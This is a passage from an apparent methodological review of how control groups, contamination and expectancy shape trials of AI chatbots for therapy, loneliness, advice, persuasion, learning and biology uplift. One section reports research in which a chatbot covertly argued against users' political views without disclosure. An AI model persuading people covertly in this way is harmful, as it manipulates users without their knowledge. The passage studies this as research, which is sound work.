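On the PHQ-9, ChatMind users improved by 2.67 points more than people who only filled in questionnaires, but by only 0.19 points more than people who talked to ChatGPT. The paper's abstract prints the 0.03 for the ChatGPT comparison with the wrong sign, which makes ChatGPT look slightly better. A company could truthfully advertise a clinically tested product with a medium-sized effect on depression if it ran only the first comparison, but not if it ran only the second.

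Even the benefit over questionnaires is fragile. It was significant on only one of the four outcomes, and only just. Kuta and colleagues used one-sided tests, which look for a difference in only one direction, and got a p-value of 0.046 after correcting for the eight comparisons they had planned. Two-sided tests would have given about 0.09. They had announced the one-sided tests in advance, so they did not choose them after seeing the results. The 2.67-point difference is also smaller than the roughly 3.3 points that researchers often treat as the smallest difference that matters to patients.

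### Why the two chatbots may still differ

The estimated difference of 0.03 between ChatMind and ChatGPT is too imprecise to show that they work equally well. To show equivalence, researchers must decide in advance the largest difference they would ignore, say 0.2 in either direction, and the whole confidence interval must fall within that margin. Here the interval runs from −0.39 to 0.46, so ChatMind could be better than ChatGPT by almost as much as it is better than questionnaires, or it could be clearly worse.

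Kuta and colleagues planned the trial around a very large effect. They calculated from an earlier trial, in which people delivered the therapy, that 16 participants per group would give at least an 80% chance of detecting d = 1.24, and set a minimum of 26 per group to allow for dropout. That effect is more than twice ChatMind's advantage over questionnaires. If ChatMind's therapy design added 0.25 to ChatGPT's effect, a trial with intervals this wide would detect it only about one time in five. Researchers would need about 430 people per group to finish the trial to have an 80% chance of showing that two equally good chatbots differ by less than 0.2. Kuta and colleagues call their study a pilot and say that detecting smaller effects was not a priority.

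Dropout makes the comparison harder to interpret, and the paper reports it inconsistently. According to the table of participants, 66% of the ChatMind group dropped out, compared with 47% of the ChatGPT group and 44% of the questionnaire group. According to the text, 64%, 60% and 65% completed the final survey, which would mean dropout was similar in all three groups. The paper's statistical test for unequal dropout fits the table, and Kuta and colleagues warn of "a substantially higher dropout rate in the AI therapy group". If the table is right, only 15 ChatMind users stayed to the end.

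People who don't benefit from an app are probably more likely to stop using it, so the results of those who remain can make it look better than it is. The main analysis included everyone in the group they started in, even if they left, but it had to estimate the missing scores from the available data. Participants who liked AI more at the start were also more likely to stay. Among people who completed the study as planned, the ranking on depression reversed, with ChatGPT very slightly ahead.

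### Who joined the ChatMind trial, and what they were promised

Kuta and colleagues recruited participants through online advertisements, emails and notifications in VOS, a well-being app from ChatMind's parent company, so many participants may already have liked this kind of product. They excluded people receiving psychiatric treatment, so the results may not apply to patients.

The only reward for taking part was access to ChatMind, which every group received after the three weeks. The questionnaire group was therefore effectively a waitlist, which may have inflated the advantage of both chatbots over it. The ChatGPT group may have been disappointed to sign up for access to ChatMind and first receive an app that anyone could download. Any disappointment should have made ChatGPT look worse, yet ChatMind still did not clearly outperform it.

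ChatGPT is close to a matched control because it offers the same kind of conversation without ChatMind's therapy design. But ChatMind's longer sessions may have given its users more contact, and nobody recorded how long people in either group talked. ChatMind users also had to enter a promotional code. The researchers could see from the app whether ChatMind users had started their sessions, while the ChatGPT group confirmed each week that they had done theirs. The proportions who completed every session, 39% in one group and 62% in the other, were therefore measured partly in different ways.

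ChatGPT may also provide some of the therapy itself, since people who use it as a therapist may get much of the same advice that ChatMind gives. Most of the ChatGPT conversations used GPT-4o, the free model in late 2024 and early 2025, and later models may compare differently with ChatMind.

Kuta had worked for the company that owns ChatMind and helped develop the app. In the trial, Kuta designed the intervention's content, recruited the participants and drafted the paper, while researchers with no link to the company analysed the data. The paper states that the company had no influence on the design or results. Kuta included a comparison that could reflect badly on the app and published the outcome, which counts against a cynical view of developer involvement. The discussion still favours ChatMind, suggesting that the app's structured approach "may have contributed to the greater descriptive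 improvements". On depression, ChatMind's advantage was 0.19 points on a 27-point scale, well within what chance would produce.

### Limbic against a workbook

Limbic, a British company, tested its therapy app, Limbic Care, against a demanding control. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* compared 322 people given the app with 218 given a digital workbook for six weeks. Both contained the same CBT lessons and exercises in the same order, with a choice of courses on worry, low mood or sleep. The app delivered them through conversation and added emotional support and guided sessions, while the workbook used text, pictures and boxes to fill in. Limbic staff co-wrote the paper, and the company's therapists wrote the workbook, modelling it on materials from Britain's National Health Service.

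The researchers expected the app to reduce symptoms more than the workbook. People opened the app 2.4 times as often and spent 3.8 times as long with it, but anxiety and depression fell by similar amounts in both groups. This null result is more informative than ChatMind's because the trial was much bigger. A simple comparison of groups this size would have about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.25.

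Because the two groups had the same curriculum, the trial tested whether conversation with AI works better than written CBT. It had no untreated group, so it can't show whether either version had any effect. A trial comparing the same app with a waiting list might well have reported that symptoms fell.

The paper also reports that anxiety fell more among people who chose to use the app's guided sessions. Participants were not randomly assigned to use these sessions, so those who did may have been more motivated or had more free time, and perhaps they would have improved more with the workbook too. The paper rightly calls this analysis exploratory. It also describes the trial as preregistered, although the trial was registered on 10 June 2024, five days after participants were invited to start.

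A 2026 trial of another chatbot, Kai, compared it with both group therapy and a control group. The control group, which Limbic's trial lacked, makes it possible to tell whether either treatment had an effect.

### What the reviews find

If weak controls inflate the benefits of chatbots, trials with waitlists should on average report larger effects than trials with active controls. Sohn, Ha and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern across 39 randomised trials in *Systematic review and meta analysis of chatbots*. On average, chatbots reduced depression by g = 0.31 (interval 0.17 to 0.46) and anxiety by g = 0.28 (0.05 to 0.51). The researchers sorted the controls into three groups (waitlist or assessment only, information or attention, and other active treatments) and found no significant difference in effect between them.

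They also rated 35 of the 39 trials at high risk of bias, mostly because participants knew their group and rated their own symptoms. For depression, they found a lopsided pattern of results, which suggests that some trials are missing. So the average may be too high, whichever control the trials used.

*Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* (2026) covers 29 trials of chatbots that deliver CBT. For depression, the difference was in the opposite direction to the one expected.

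| Outcome | Effect against passive controls | Effect against active controls | p-value for the difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Depression | 0.49 (0.29 to 0.69), 12 trials | 0.60 (0.35 to 0.85), 15 trials | 0.46 |
| Anxiety | 0.28 (0.19 to 0.37), 12 trials | 0.18 (−0.02 to 0.39), 13 trials | 0.37 |

Most of these chatbots followed rules or used narrow forms of AI. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pooled 14 trials of generative chatbots and found an average effect of 0.30. Effects were 0.20 larger in trials with passive controls than in trials with active ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.45). It shrank to 0.07 after adjustment for the chatbot's purpose and for human help.

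In *Current evidence on the efficacy of mental health smartphone apps for symptoms of depression and anxiety*, Linardon and colleagues (2024) had far more data, from 176 trials of apps of all kinds, and did find larger effects against inactive controls.

The reviews' effect sizes are not all on the same scale. Sohn and colleagues compared people's scores at the end of treatment. The review of CBT chatbots compared changes since the start, and where a trial did not report how much those changes varied, it assumed a correlation of 0.85 between first and last depression scores. With that correlation,

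standard deviation of changes = √(2 − 2 × 0.85) × standard deviation of scores ≈ 0.55 × standard deviation of scores

Dividing by a number about half as large nearly doubles the effect size. An effect of 0.30 on Sohn and colleagues' scale would become about 0.55, which is the review's average for depression. The review attributes its larger average to the strength of CBT, but the smaller divisor may explain much of it.

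### How the results can all be true

The word "active" covers very different controls. In the review of CBT chatbots, it includes usual care, psychological placebos, attention controls and rival treatments. Zhang and colleagues also count routine care and ordinary support at school as active. For someone who isn't in treatment, usual care may mean no care. Cuijpers and colleagues, by contrast, kept usual care as a separate category in their review of psychotherapy trials. Even a real alternative can be a weak control if people barely use it. Limbic's workbook users spent far less time on their materials than its app users did.

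The chatbot reviews also have few trials, and their results vary widely. Based on the intervals in the review of CBT chatbots, the difference for depression between passive and active controls could be anywhere from −0.40 to 0.18. A comparison this imprecise has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.41 or larger. With 176 trials whose results varied as much, the same method would have that chance of detecting a difference of about 0.16, which may be why Linardon and colleagues found a difference and the others did not. Zhang and colleagues' estimate is even less precise. Its interval, roughly −0.45 to 0.85, includes both no inflation and more inflation than anyone has found in psychotherapy.

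The upper limit of 0.18, though, is below the gap of about 0.3 that Cuijpers and colleagues found between waitlist and usual-care trials of psychotherapy for depression. If chatbot trials with active and passive controls were otherwise alike, the review would be evidence against inflation of that size.

The trials' populations may not be alike. Sohn and colleagues found an effect of 0.64 on depression in people with clinical conditions, 0.34 in people with milder problems and 0.07 in everyone else. Suppose an active control halves a chatbot's measured effect in every population.

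| Participants | Effect against passive control | Effect against active control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinical | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Non-clinical | 0.20 | 0.10 |

If eight in ten active-control trials recruit clinical participants but only two in ten passive-control trials do, the average effect is 0.26 in the active-control trials and 0.28 in the passive-control trials. A review would find almost no difference, even though using an active control halves the effect in both populations. Researchers may well choose controls this way, since it is harder to leave ill people without help. The opposite mix would exaggerate the control's effect, so the larger effects that Linardon and colleagues found against inactive controls could also come partly from differences between the trials.

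Waitlists may inflate measured effects less in chatbot trials than in therapy trials. Someone who waits three weeks for a free app has less reason to be disappointed, or to put off other kinds of help, than someone who waits months for a therapist. No trial has tested this by putting some people on a waitlist for a chatbot and promising others nothing.

Removing outliers can hide the effect of strict controls. When the review of CBT chatbots removed five trials with unusual depression results, the average effect rose from 0.55 to 0.65, which the review presents as a sign that its finding is robust. Three of the five trials had active controls, including Limbic's trial with the matched workbook. But strict controls should produce smaller effects, so removing such trials as outliers discards some of the most useful evidence.

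A trial with two control groups, such as ChatMind's, avoids most of these problems because it assigns people to each control at random. The reviews contain few such comparisons. Zhang and colleagues excluded every trial whose control group also used a chatbot, so their average doesn't measure what a therapy chatbot adds for someone who already has ChatGPT.

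## Control conditions in studies of advice, companionship, persuasion and risk

Hundreds of millions of people talk to general assistants such as ChatGPT every week, so a trial of one has no obvious comparison. Someone with a sore knee who didn't ask the assistant being tested might ignore the knee, search the web, ring a friend who is a nurse, or ask an older chatbot. Researchers can use any of these as the control condition.

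A comparison with no AI shows whether the chatbot has any effect. Web search is a better comparison for people deciding where to look things up, and a human adviser is better for people deciding whether software could replace one. Comparing a new model with the previous one shows what a release adds, but the result is easy to misread. If each of ten new models makes people 2 percentage points better at a task, no trial of ordinary size will detect any single step, even though the total gain is 20 points. Researchers can also compare two versions of one model, for example with and without memory of past conversations. This isolates the feature well, but any effect that both versions share cancels out.

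### Contamination

Contamination is the use of AI by members of a control group who should have gone without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* treats it as likely in online studies, because AI tools are freely available. If the controls who use AI gain as much from it as the treated group does, then:

observed d = true d × (share of the AI group using AI − share of the control group using AI)

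Suppose the true effect is 0.5 and everyone in the AI group uses the AI. If 30% of the controls use it too, the trial will show 0.5 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.35. People in the AI group may also ignore the tool, which shrinks the measured effect further.

| AI group using AI | Controls using AI | Observed d | People per group for an 80% chance of detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0% | 0.50 | about 64 |
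| 100% | 30% | 0.35 | about 130 |
| 80% | 30% | 0.25 | about 250 |
| 100% | 60% | 0.20 | about 390 |

A team that expects no contamination and recruits 64 people per group has only about a 50% chance of detecting a true effect of d = 0.5 if 30% of its controls use AI. The loss is smaller if those controls use a less effective tool than the treated group does. If they get half the benefit, the observed effect is 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.25, or about 0.43. Contamination shrinks harmful effects in the same way, so a true d of −0.5 would appear as −0.35 if 30% of controls experienced the full effect.

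Researchers can estimate the undiluted effect by dividing the observed effect by the difference in AI use between the groups, which here gives 0.35 / 0.7 = 0.5. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends first comparing the groups as assigned, then using this kind of correction as a check. The correction needs accurate data on who used AI, and controls who broke the rules have a reason to hide it. If 30% of controls used AI but only 10% admit it, the corrected effect is 0.35 / 0.9, or 0.39. Logs and screen recordings are more reliable than asking participants.

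Excluding control participants who break the rules by using AI undoes the random assignment. These participants may be the keenest in the group or the ones struggling most, and similar people remain in the AI group.

Whether AI use in a control group counts as contamination depends on the research question. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* describes a five-week study in which researchers encouraged 89 people to use one of four AI tools for social and emotional conversations, while 60 others used the internet and AI as usual. The design included the second group's AI use, so a difference between the groups would show what encouragement adds to ordinary habits in a population that already has AI, not how AI affects people who would otherwise never use it.

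### Loneliness and companionship

In one experiment from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas and colleagues asked people to spend 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, watching YouTube or doing nothing, which meant sitting alone without a device or pet. Everyone rated their loneliness before and after.

The published averages and test statistics are enough to work out the chatbot's advantage over each alternative.

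| Alternative | Its users' change in loneliness | Chatbot users' change | Chatbot's advantage (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doing nothing | +4.9 | −6.8 | 11.7 (6.9 to 16.5) |
| YouTube | −3.1 | −6.8 | 3.7 (−1.0 to 8.4) |
| Another person | −7.1 | −6.8 | −0.4 (−6.9 to 6.2) |

The chatbot looks very effective compared with doing nothing, but more than a third of that advantage comes from the control group getting lonelier. Few people spend a spare 15 minutes alone without even a pet for company, so this control is worse than ordinary life. De Freitas and colleagues concluded that only talking to another person relieved loneliness as much as the chatbot did, and that YouTube did not relieve it, but they based this on separate tests of each group's change. Direct comparisons of the chatbot with YouTube and with a human are both inconclusive because the groups were small (54 chatbot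 users, 37 YouTube viewers and 46 people who talked to a human).

The researchers also had a group talk to a chatbot that posed as a human. Only 37% believed it was human, and they analyzed only those 32 people, whose loneliness fell by 9.9 points. People who believe a chatbot is human may differ from people who see through it, so this group is no longer fairly comparable with the others.

A second experiment lasted a week. One group talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes a day, and the control group only answered the loneliness questions, which took 1.4 minutes on average. Loneliness fell over the week in both groups. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the daily check-ins may have felt caring.

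The main comparison found that the chatbot group's loneliness just after each chat was about 5 points lower than the control group's single daily rating. But the chatbot users averaged 36.6 before each chat, while the control group's average for the week works out at roughly 35 to 36, so the relief had mostly gone by the next day. The experiment is good evidence that people feel less lonely straight after a chat, but much weaker evidence that a week of chatting makes them less lonely in general. Having the control group spend 15 minutes on something else before rating their loneliness would have made the timing equal.

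Other studies have used more closely matched controls. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) asked everyone to write about the same topics. One group moved on to the next topic after writing, as in a journal, while the other got replies from a chatbot and continued the conversation. Chatbot conversations improved people's momentary well-being. Because both groups wrote, the benefit of putting a problem into words can't explain the difference, but the chatbot group also spent longer on each topic, which could explain some of it. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, the control group played text-based word games, so both groups had a daily task on a screen. Over three weeks, the companion chatbot had no significant overall effect on people's social lives.

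The trial by Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI had no group without a chatbot, as they acknowledge. They combined three kinds of chatbot (text, a neutral voice and an engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (open-ended, personal and impersonal) to make nine groups, and used text and open-ended conversation as the controls. Participants were on average less lonely after four weeks, but without a group that didn't use a chatbot, the trial can't show whether chatbots caused the improvement. In the loneliness experiment, people who only answered questions improved too.

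Open-ended conversation is also an awkward control for personal conversation, because people can bring up personal matters in it. Impersonal conversation would have been a cleaner control. If 40% of the open-ended talk were personal, and the effect were proportional to the share of personal talk, the measured difference would be only 60% of the difference between personal and impersonal conversation. This is the contamination formula with personal conversation in place of AI use.

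The press paid most attention to the finding that heavier users fared worse. Fang and colleagues did not assign people to heavy or light use, and average use was only about five minutes a day. They adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which largely addresses the objection that lonely people use chatbots more. But this doesn't account for events during the study, such as a break-up in the second week that makes someone lonelier and also leads them to talk to the chatbot more. Measuring each person's change in loneliness would not solve this, because the break-up would affect that change too. To find out whether heavy use causes loneliness, researchers would have to assign the amount of use at random.

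A revised version of the paper reports no significant effects of the nine assigned conditions and emphasizes that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. The randomized comparison therefore suggests that voice and topic matter little over four weeks. It does not show whether using a chatbot at all is good or bad for people.

### Personal advice

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships. The controls talked to the same model about a hobby or interest, so that the researchers could separate the effect of discussing a problem from the effect of talking to a friendly chatbot.

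Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of people in the advice groups reported that they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5% of the controls. The controls had advice to follow because GPT-4o offered about 0.4 pieces of advice per exchange even when discussing hobbies. The control condition therefore included a good deal of the advice whose effects were being tested.

The 75.6% figure on its own overstates the model's influence. If a chatbot tells someone to go to bed earlier, they may have been planning to anyway, and would still truthfully report following the advice. To measure how far the model changed behaviour, researchers would need to ask people before the conversation what they intended to do, or give a control group the same problem to think over without AI. The 16-point gap over hobby conversations does not isolate the model's influence either, because advice about a hobby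 differs from advice about a marriage in how much it demands of people, how urgent it is and how often they have a chance to act on it.

Straight after the conversation, well-being was slightly lower in the advice groups than in the control group, which had talked about hobbies. By the follow-up the difference had disappeared (−0.02 on a combined score, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.04). Luettgau and colleagues write in their abstract that advice "temporarily reduced well-being". That is true relative to the control group, but advice looked mildly harmful because, as they explain in their discussion, talking about hobbies gave people a brief lift.

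The trial suggests that discussing a personal problem with GPT-4o leaves people no better or worse off a few weeks later than discussing a hobby with it. It can't show whether both conversations helped, both did harm or neither had any effect. About 6 to 8% of people in every group crossed a threshold for depression or anxiety, or got clearly worse on a short questionnaire. That could be the ordinary rate at which people's mood worsens over a few weeks, but checking this would require a group that talked to no chatbot.

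The trial's GPT-4o was also safer than the version the public used. A second model screened each reply and had potentially harmful ones rewritten before anyone saw them. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one such reply. The filter was a sensible protection, but it removed some of the harm that a study of ordinary chatbot use should count.

Luettgau and colleagues also varied the model's behaviour within the advice groups. When the model had personal information about the user, 77.7% of people followed its advice, compared with 73.6% when it did not. This comparison of two versions of one model is convincing because little else differed.

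A similar experiment at Google DeepMind had an imperfectly matched control. In *Tailored to you*, 992 people discussed their relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. One version had a summary of the user's answers to a survey, another had summaries of earlier conversations, and the control version had no personal information. After the first day, people in both personalised groups were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice than the controls were (d = −0.41 and −0.35). But the memory group had no earlier conversations to draw on that day, so it differed from the controls only in the model's instructions, which described how to personalise replies. The researchers point this out in a footnote. The wording of the prompt may therefore have caused what looks like a reaction to the chatbot having personal information.

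Closeness to the chatbot rose by about 0.15 points a day in all three groups, and so did its perceived usefulness. The researchers attribute this to repeated exposure, but because the only evidence is a change over time, answering the same questions every day could also explain part of it. Comfort with asking friends and experts for advice fell over the week in the control group and the group with memory, but not in the survey group, which ended significantly more comfortable with asking experts than the controls. That difference is experimental evidence that a chatbot's design affects how people feel about human advice. The fall itself is only a before-and-after change, because the study had no group without a chatbot. Such a group could have answered the questions about advice, though not the ones about closeness to the chatbot.

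### Web search as the alternative

For someone who wants information, the most likely alternative to a chatbot is a search engine. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues compared the two in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) and found that people learned about as much from talking to an AI as from doing their own searches. So a voter who switches from searching to chatting should be no less well informed, at least on the kind of issue tested. We can't infer from this result how switching to a chatbot would affect someone who would otherwise read a good newspaper.

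*New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) reports that chatbots were less helpful than search engines to members of the public making medical decisions, partly because they gave inaccurate and inconsistent information. Chatbots and search did equally well on politics, but that result is no basis for a claim about health.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises researchers to give both groups the same interface, with the AI switched off for the control group. That is good advice for a trial of an AI feature inside a program. But when a trial compares an AI with web search, the interface is part of what people are choosing between, and making the two look alike would produce something that nobody uses.

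Search engines increasingly show AI-written answers above the links. Unless researchers block these answers or record who reads them, a "search" group may read a fair amount of AI-written text without the researchers knowing. This exposure is realistic if the study asks what a chatbot adds to search as people now find it, but it contaminates the control group if the study asks what AI adds to a web without AI.

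### Persuasion

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether AI changes opinions by using a non-political chat with ChatGPT as the control. They also compared AI with several human persuaders to test whether it changes opinions better than people do. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

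| AI compared with | AI's advantage, in percentage points (95% interval) |
| --- | --- |
| Non-political chat | about 13 |
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| The same debaters after coaching | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

Hackenburg and colleagues compared the AI with a strong group of human persuaders. The 56 debaters included four world champions, and they chose the policies they wanted to argue for, had about eight hours of paid preparation and earned bonuses for doing well. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. The AI's win is therefore much harder to dismiss than a win over uninterested crowd workers would be.

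The advantage over non-political chat is the relevant figure for someone worried about AI changing voters' minds, because a voter who talks to a persuasive chatbot would usually not have talked to a champion debater otherwise. The advantage over debaters matters to a campaign deciding whether to use AI or human persuaders. Citing only that 4-point advantage would make AI persuasion look minor, although the AI moved opinion by about 13 points.

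To test why the AI won, the researchers also limited it to roughly human length and speed. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the unrestricted AI's averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once. With the limits in place, the AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, from −1.7 to 1.6). Its advantage therefore seems to come from how much information it can supply in a short time. The restricted AI is an excellent control for testing that explanation but a poor one for judging risk, since nobody who uses AI to persuade people would limit it this way.

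In another experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. The canvassers earned £140 an hour but, unlike the debaters, had no paid preparation or live practice. They also had to work by text, so the result shows that AI raises more money in typed conversation, but the experiment did not compare it with door-to-door canvassing.

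In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested covert persuasion on 3,160 people. A chatbot argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, without disclosing that it was trying to persuade them. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. Secrecy alone can't explain the gap, because the open conversation focused on the policy, while the covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to arise. The comparison is still useful for judging the two methods as they might be used in practice. It suggests that experiments with one intense conversation are a poor guide to how a slightly slanted everyday assistant would affect opinion.

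### Learning

Few studies of AI in education have a usable comparison. *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (Education Week, 2026) describes a Stanford review that found 1,686 papers, of which only 52, or 3%, could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. A trial that only compares "AI" with "no AI" mixes these uses, so its result will depend on which one the students preferred.

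A study with a control group also needs to report what that group did. Weidlich and colleagues (2025) argue in *ChatGPT in Education: An Effect in Search of a Cause* that many studies of ChatGPT confuse the effect of the technology with that of the teaching method used with it. Suppose one class practises essay-writing with instant feedback from ChatGPT while another attends the usual lectures. If the first class writes better essays, the practice and feedback may be the reason, and a teacher or a simpler program could also have provided them. A fair test of ChatGPT would give the second class equal practice with feedback from another source. But lectures are the relevant comparison for a school that has no other source of instant feedback.

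### Dangerous tasks

Trials of dangerous uplift usually measure what AI adds to the information that anyone can already find. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with the internet alone or with AI models as well. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it, and the difference was not significant.

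This is only partly reassuring about mid-2025 models. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −10 to +7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with AI doubling the completion rate. A trial of this size would have had only about a one in four chance of detecting a doubling. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect, AI would have had to raise the rate from 6.6% to about 22%. The AI group also did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of those differences was significant either.

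The outcome was part of the difficulty, because when hardly anyone in either group completes the work, the result depends on a handful of people. A strong control also leaves a smaller difference to find. Here is an invented trial with 75 people per group, in which a quarter of those with AI succeed.

| Controls can use | Controls who succeed | AI group who succeed | Uplift | Chance of a significant result |
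| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 5% | 25% | 20 points | 95% |
| The internet | 20% | 25% | 5 points | 11% |

The AI's capability and its users' capability are the same in both rows. Researchers would need about 1,100 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the uplift when the control group uses the internet, far too many for a laboratory trial. A developer who chose that control and recruited 75 people per group would almost certainly be able to report "no significant uplift".

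The internet is still the right control for measuring what a model adds, but a non-significant result doesn't show that the effect is negligible. As in the comparison of ChatMind with ChatGPT, showing that would require a margin set in advance, here the smallest uplift worth worrying about. Researchers should also report the percentage of people who succeed with AI, not just the difference from the control group. If 25% of novices can do something dangerous with AI, that matters even if 20% could already do it with a search engine.

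### When a weak control is the cautious choice

A weak control makes a tutor look more beneficial, and it makes a model that helps novices in a laboratory look more dangerous. A company making a cautious claim for its tutor should therefore compare it with the best available alternative, but a government that wants to be cautious about a dangerous capability has more reason to start with a weak control, because a strong one could hide a real increase in risk.

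This kind of caution might lead a government to restrict a model that helps people no more than a public library would, because the trial compared it with having no resources at all. If the budget allows, a risk study can include one control group with internet access and another with no resources. Comparison with the first group shows what the model adds, and comparison with the second shows how much people's tools help them in total.

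Harm to mood needs separate discussion because the control condition can itself make people feel better or worse. In a hypothetical example, a companion chatbot makes its users 2 points lonelier than they would be in ordinary life.

| Control group | Change in control group's loneliness | Change in chatbot group's loneliness | What the trial appears to show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary life | 0 | +2 | Chatbot makes people 2 points lonelier |
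| Sitting alone | +3 | +2 | Chatbot makes people 1 point less lonely |
| Another companion chatbot | +2 | +2 | No effect |
| Time with friends | −3 | +2 | Chatbot makes people 5 points lonelier |

Sitting alone is usually considered a weak control, but here it changes the result from a harm to a benefit. A waiting list could do the same if waiting makes people feel worse. Comparing the chatbot with time with friends gives the most alarming figure, but that comparison is right only for people who would be with friends if they weren't talking to the chatbot.

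## How users' expectations affect results

Most people who join a study of a chatbot have already heard a lot about AI, and nearly all of them can tell whether they were given a chatbot. Their expectations can therefore change how they feel, how hard they try and how they answer questions. The term "placebo effect" is often used for several different effects of expectation, which distort results in different ways.

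### Expectancy, placebo responses and related effects

| Effect | What happens | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expectancy | Someone believes in advance that AI will help or harm them | Programmers predict that AI will speed up their work |
| Placebo response | The belief itself changes how the person feels or performs | People react faster because they think an AI is helping them |
| Demand effect | The person guesses what the researchers hope to find, and acts or answers accordingly | Programmers use AI more than usual because they are in a study of AI |
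| Novelty | A new thing holds people's interest for a while | Users of a new therapy app improve mostly in the first weeks |
| Being observed | People behave differently because someone is watching | Programmers take fewer breaks while they record their screens |
| Disappointment in the control group | People who miss out on the AI feel worse or try less | Programmers leave tasks unfinished when they can't use AI |
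| Extra effort in the control group | People without the AI work harder to keep up | Pupils without an AI tutor study more because their classmates have one |

The examples about breaks and pupils are hypothetical. The others come from studies. Users of the therapy app did improve early in the Therabot trial, but something other than novelty could have caused this.

An expectation is a belief that may or may not affect the outcome. A placebo response is a real change in the person. Novelty, observation, disappointment and extra effort also cause real changes, but these may fade or never occur outside a study. It is a mistake to attribute these changes to the AI or to assume that they will last.

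Demand effects can be measurement errors or real changes. If someone whose mood hasn't changed ticks "much better" to please the researchers, the questionnaire records an improvement that didn't happen. A programmer who uses AI on every task because the researchers seem to want it really does work differently, but not as they would outside the study.

Errors in what people report bias a trial only if they differ between the groups:

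measured difference = real difference + reporting error in the AI group − reporting error in the control group

If everyone overstates their improvement by 1 point, the errors cancel out when the groups are compared. If only the AI group does so, and the standard deviation is 6 points, the effect size d rises by 0.17. Being observed often affects both groups equally, but disappointment and extra effort affect only the control group. Disappointment, one of the proposed explanations for poor results on waiting lists, usually makes the AI look better, while extra effort makes it look worse.

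### Expecting to improve and improving

In 2011, Constantino and colleagues pooled 46 samples of psychotherapy patients, totaling 8,016 people. Patients who expected more from treatment, beforehand or at the first session, tended to have better outcomes. The correlation was 0.12, equivalent to d = 0.24. In a 2018 meta-analysis of 81 samples, they found d = 0.36, or a correlation of about 0.18.

This d measures the difference between patients with higher and lower expectations, all of whom had therapy, so it isn't comparable with a therapy's advantage over a control group. A correlation of 0.18 means that a patient whose expectations are one standard deviation above average tends to have an outcome about 0.18 standard deviations better than average. Expectations account for about 3% of the variance in outcomes.

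The correlation does not show that expecting to recover causes recovery. Patients with milder problems may have higher expectations and may also recover more, whatever they expect. Some patients may judge their chances well, just as some researchers may favour a therapy because it works. Expectations also change during treatment, so a patient who sounds hopeful after a session or two may already be getting better. Visla, Constantino and Flückiger (2021), in *Predictors of Change in Patient Treatment Outcome Expectation*, found that patients' expectations rose on average during CBT for generalised anxiety, by an amount that depended partly on early treatment factors and on the therapist.

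Even so, the correlation gives a rough idea of how much expectancy could matter. If the correlation were entirely causal, and people given a chatbot had expectations of improvement one standard deviation higher than the controls did, expectancy would add about 0.18 to the chatbot's measured effect. Sohn and colleagues found that chatbots had an average effect of 0.31 on depression, so a bias of this size would be more than half of that effect.

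### Experiments with fake AI

Researchers can test whether users' beliefs affect results by assigning the beliefs at random. In a sham-AI experiment, they tell people that an AI is helping them when no AI is running, so any difference in results comes from the description.

Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, had people unscramble words online. The analysis of their first experiment included 255 people. One group was told that the software would adjust the difficulty according to their mistakes, another that an AI would adjust it by reading their stress through a webcam, and the third that nothing would adjust it. Everyone got the same puzzles. The mistakes group expected to do better than the group told there was no adjustment, and afterwards still thought they had. The webcam story had no significant effect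 on either rating. The three groups solved 71%, 68% and 71% of the puzzles, respectively.

In the second experiment, 75 people did 40 puzzles with the supposed webcam AI and 40 without it. They expected to solve 24.4 with it and 21.1 without. They solved about 24.5 and 24.3, yet afterwards they still rated their performance as better with the AI.

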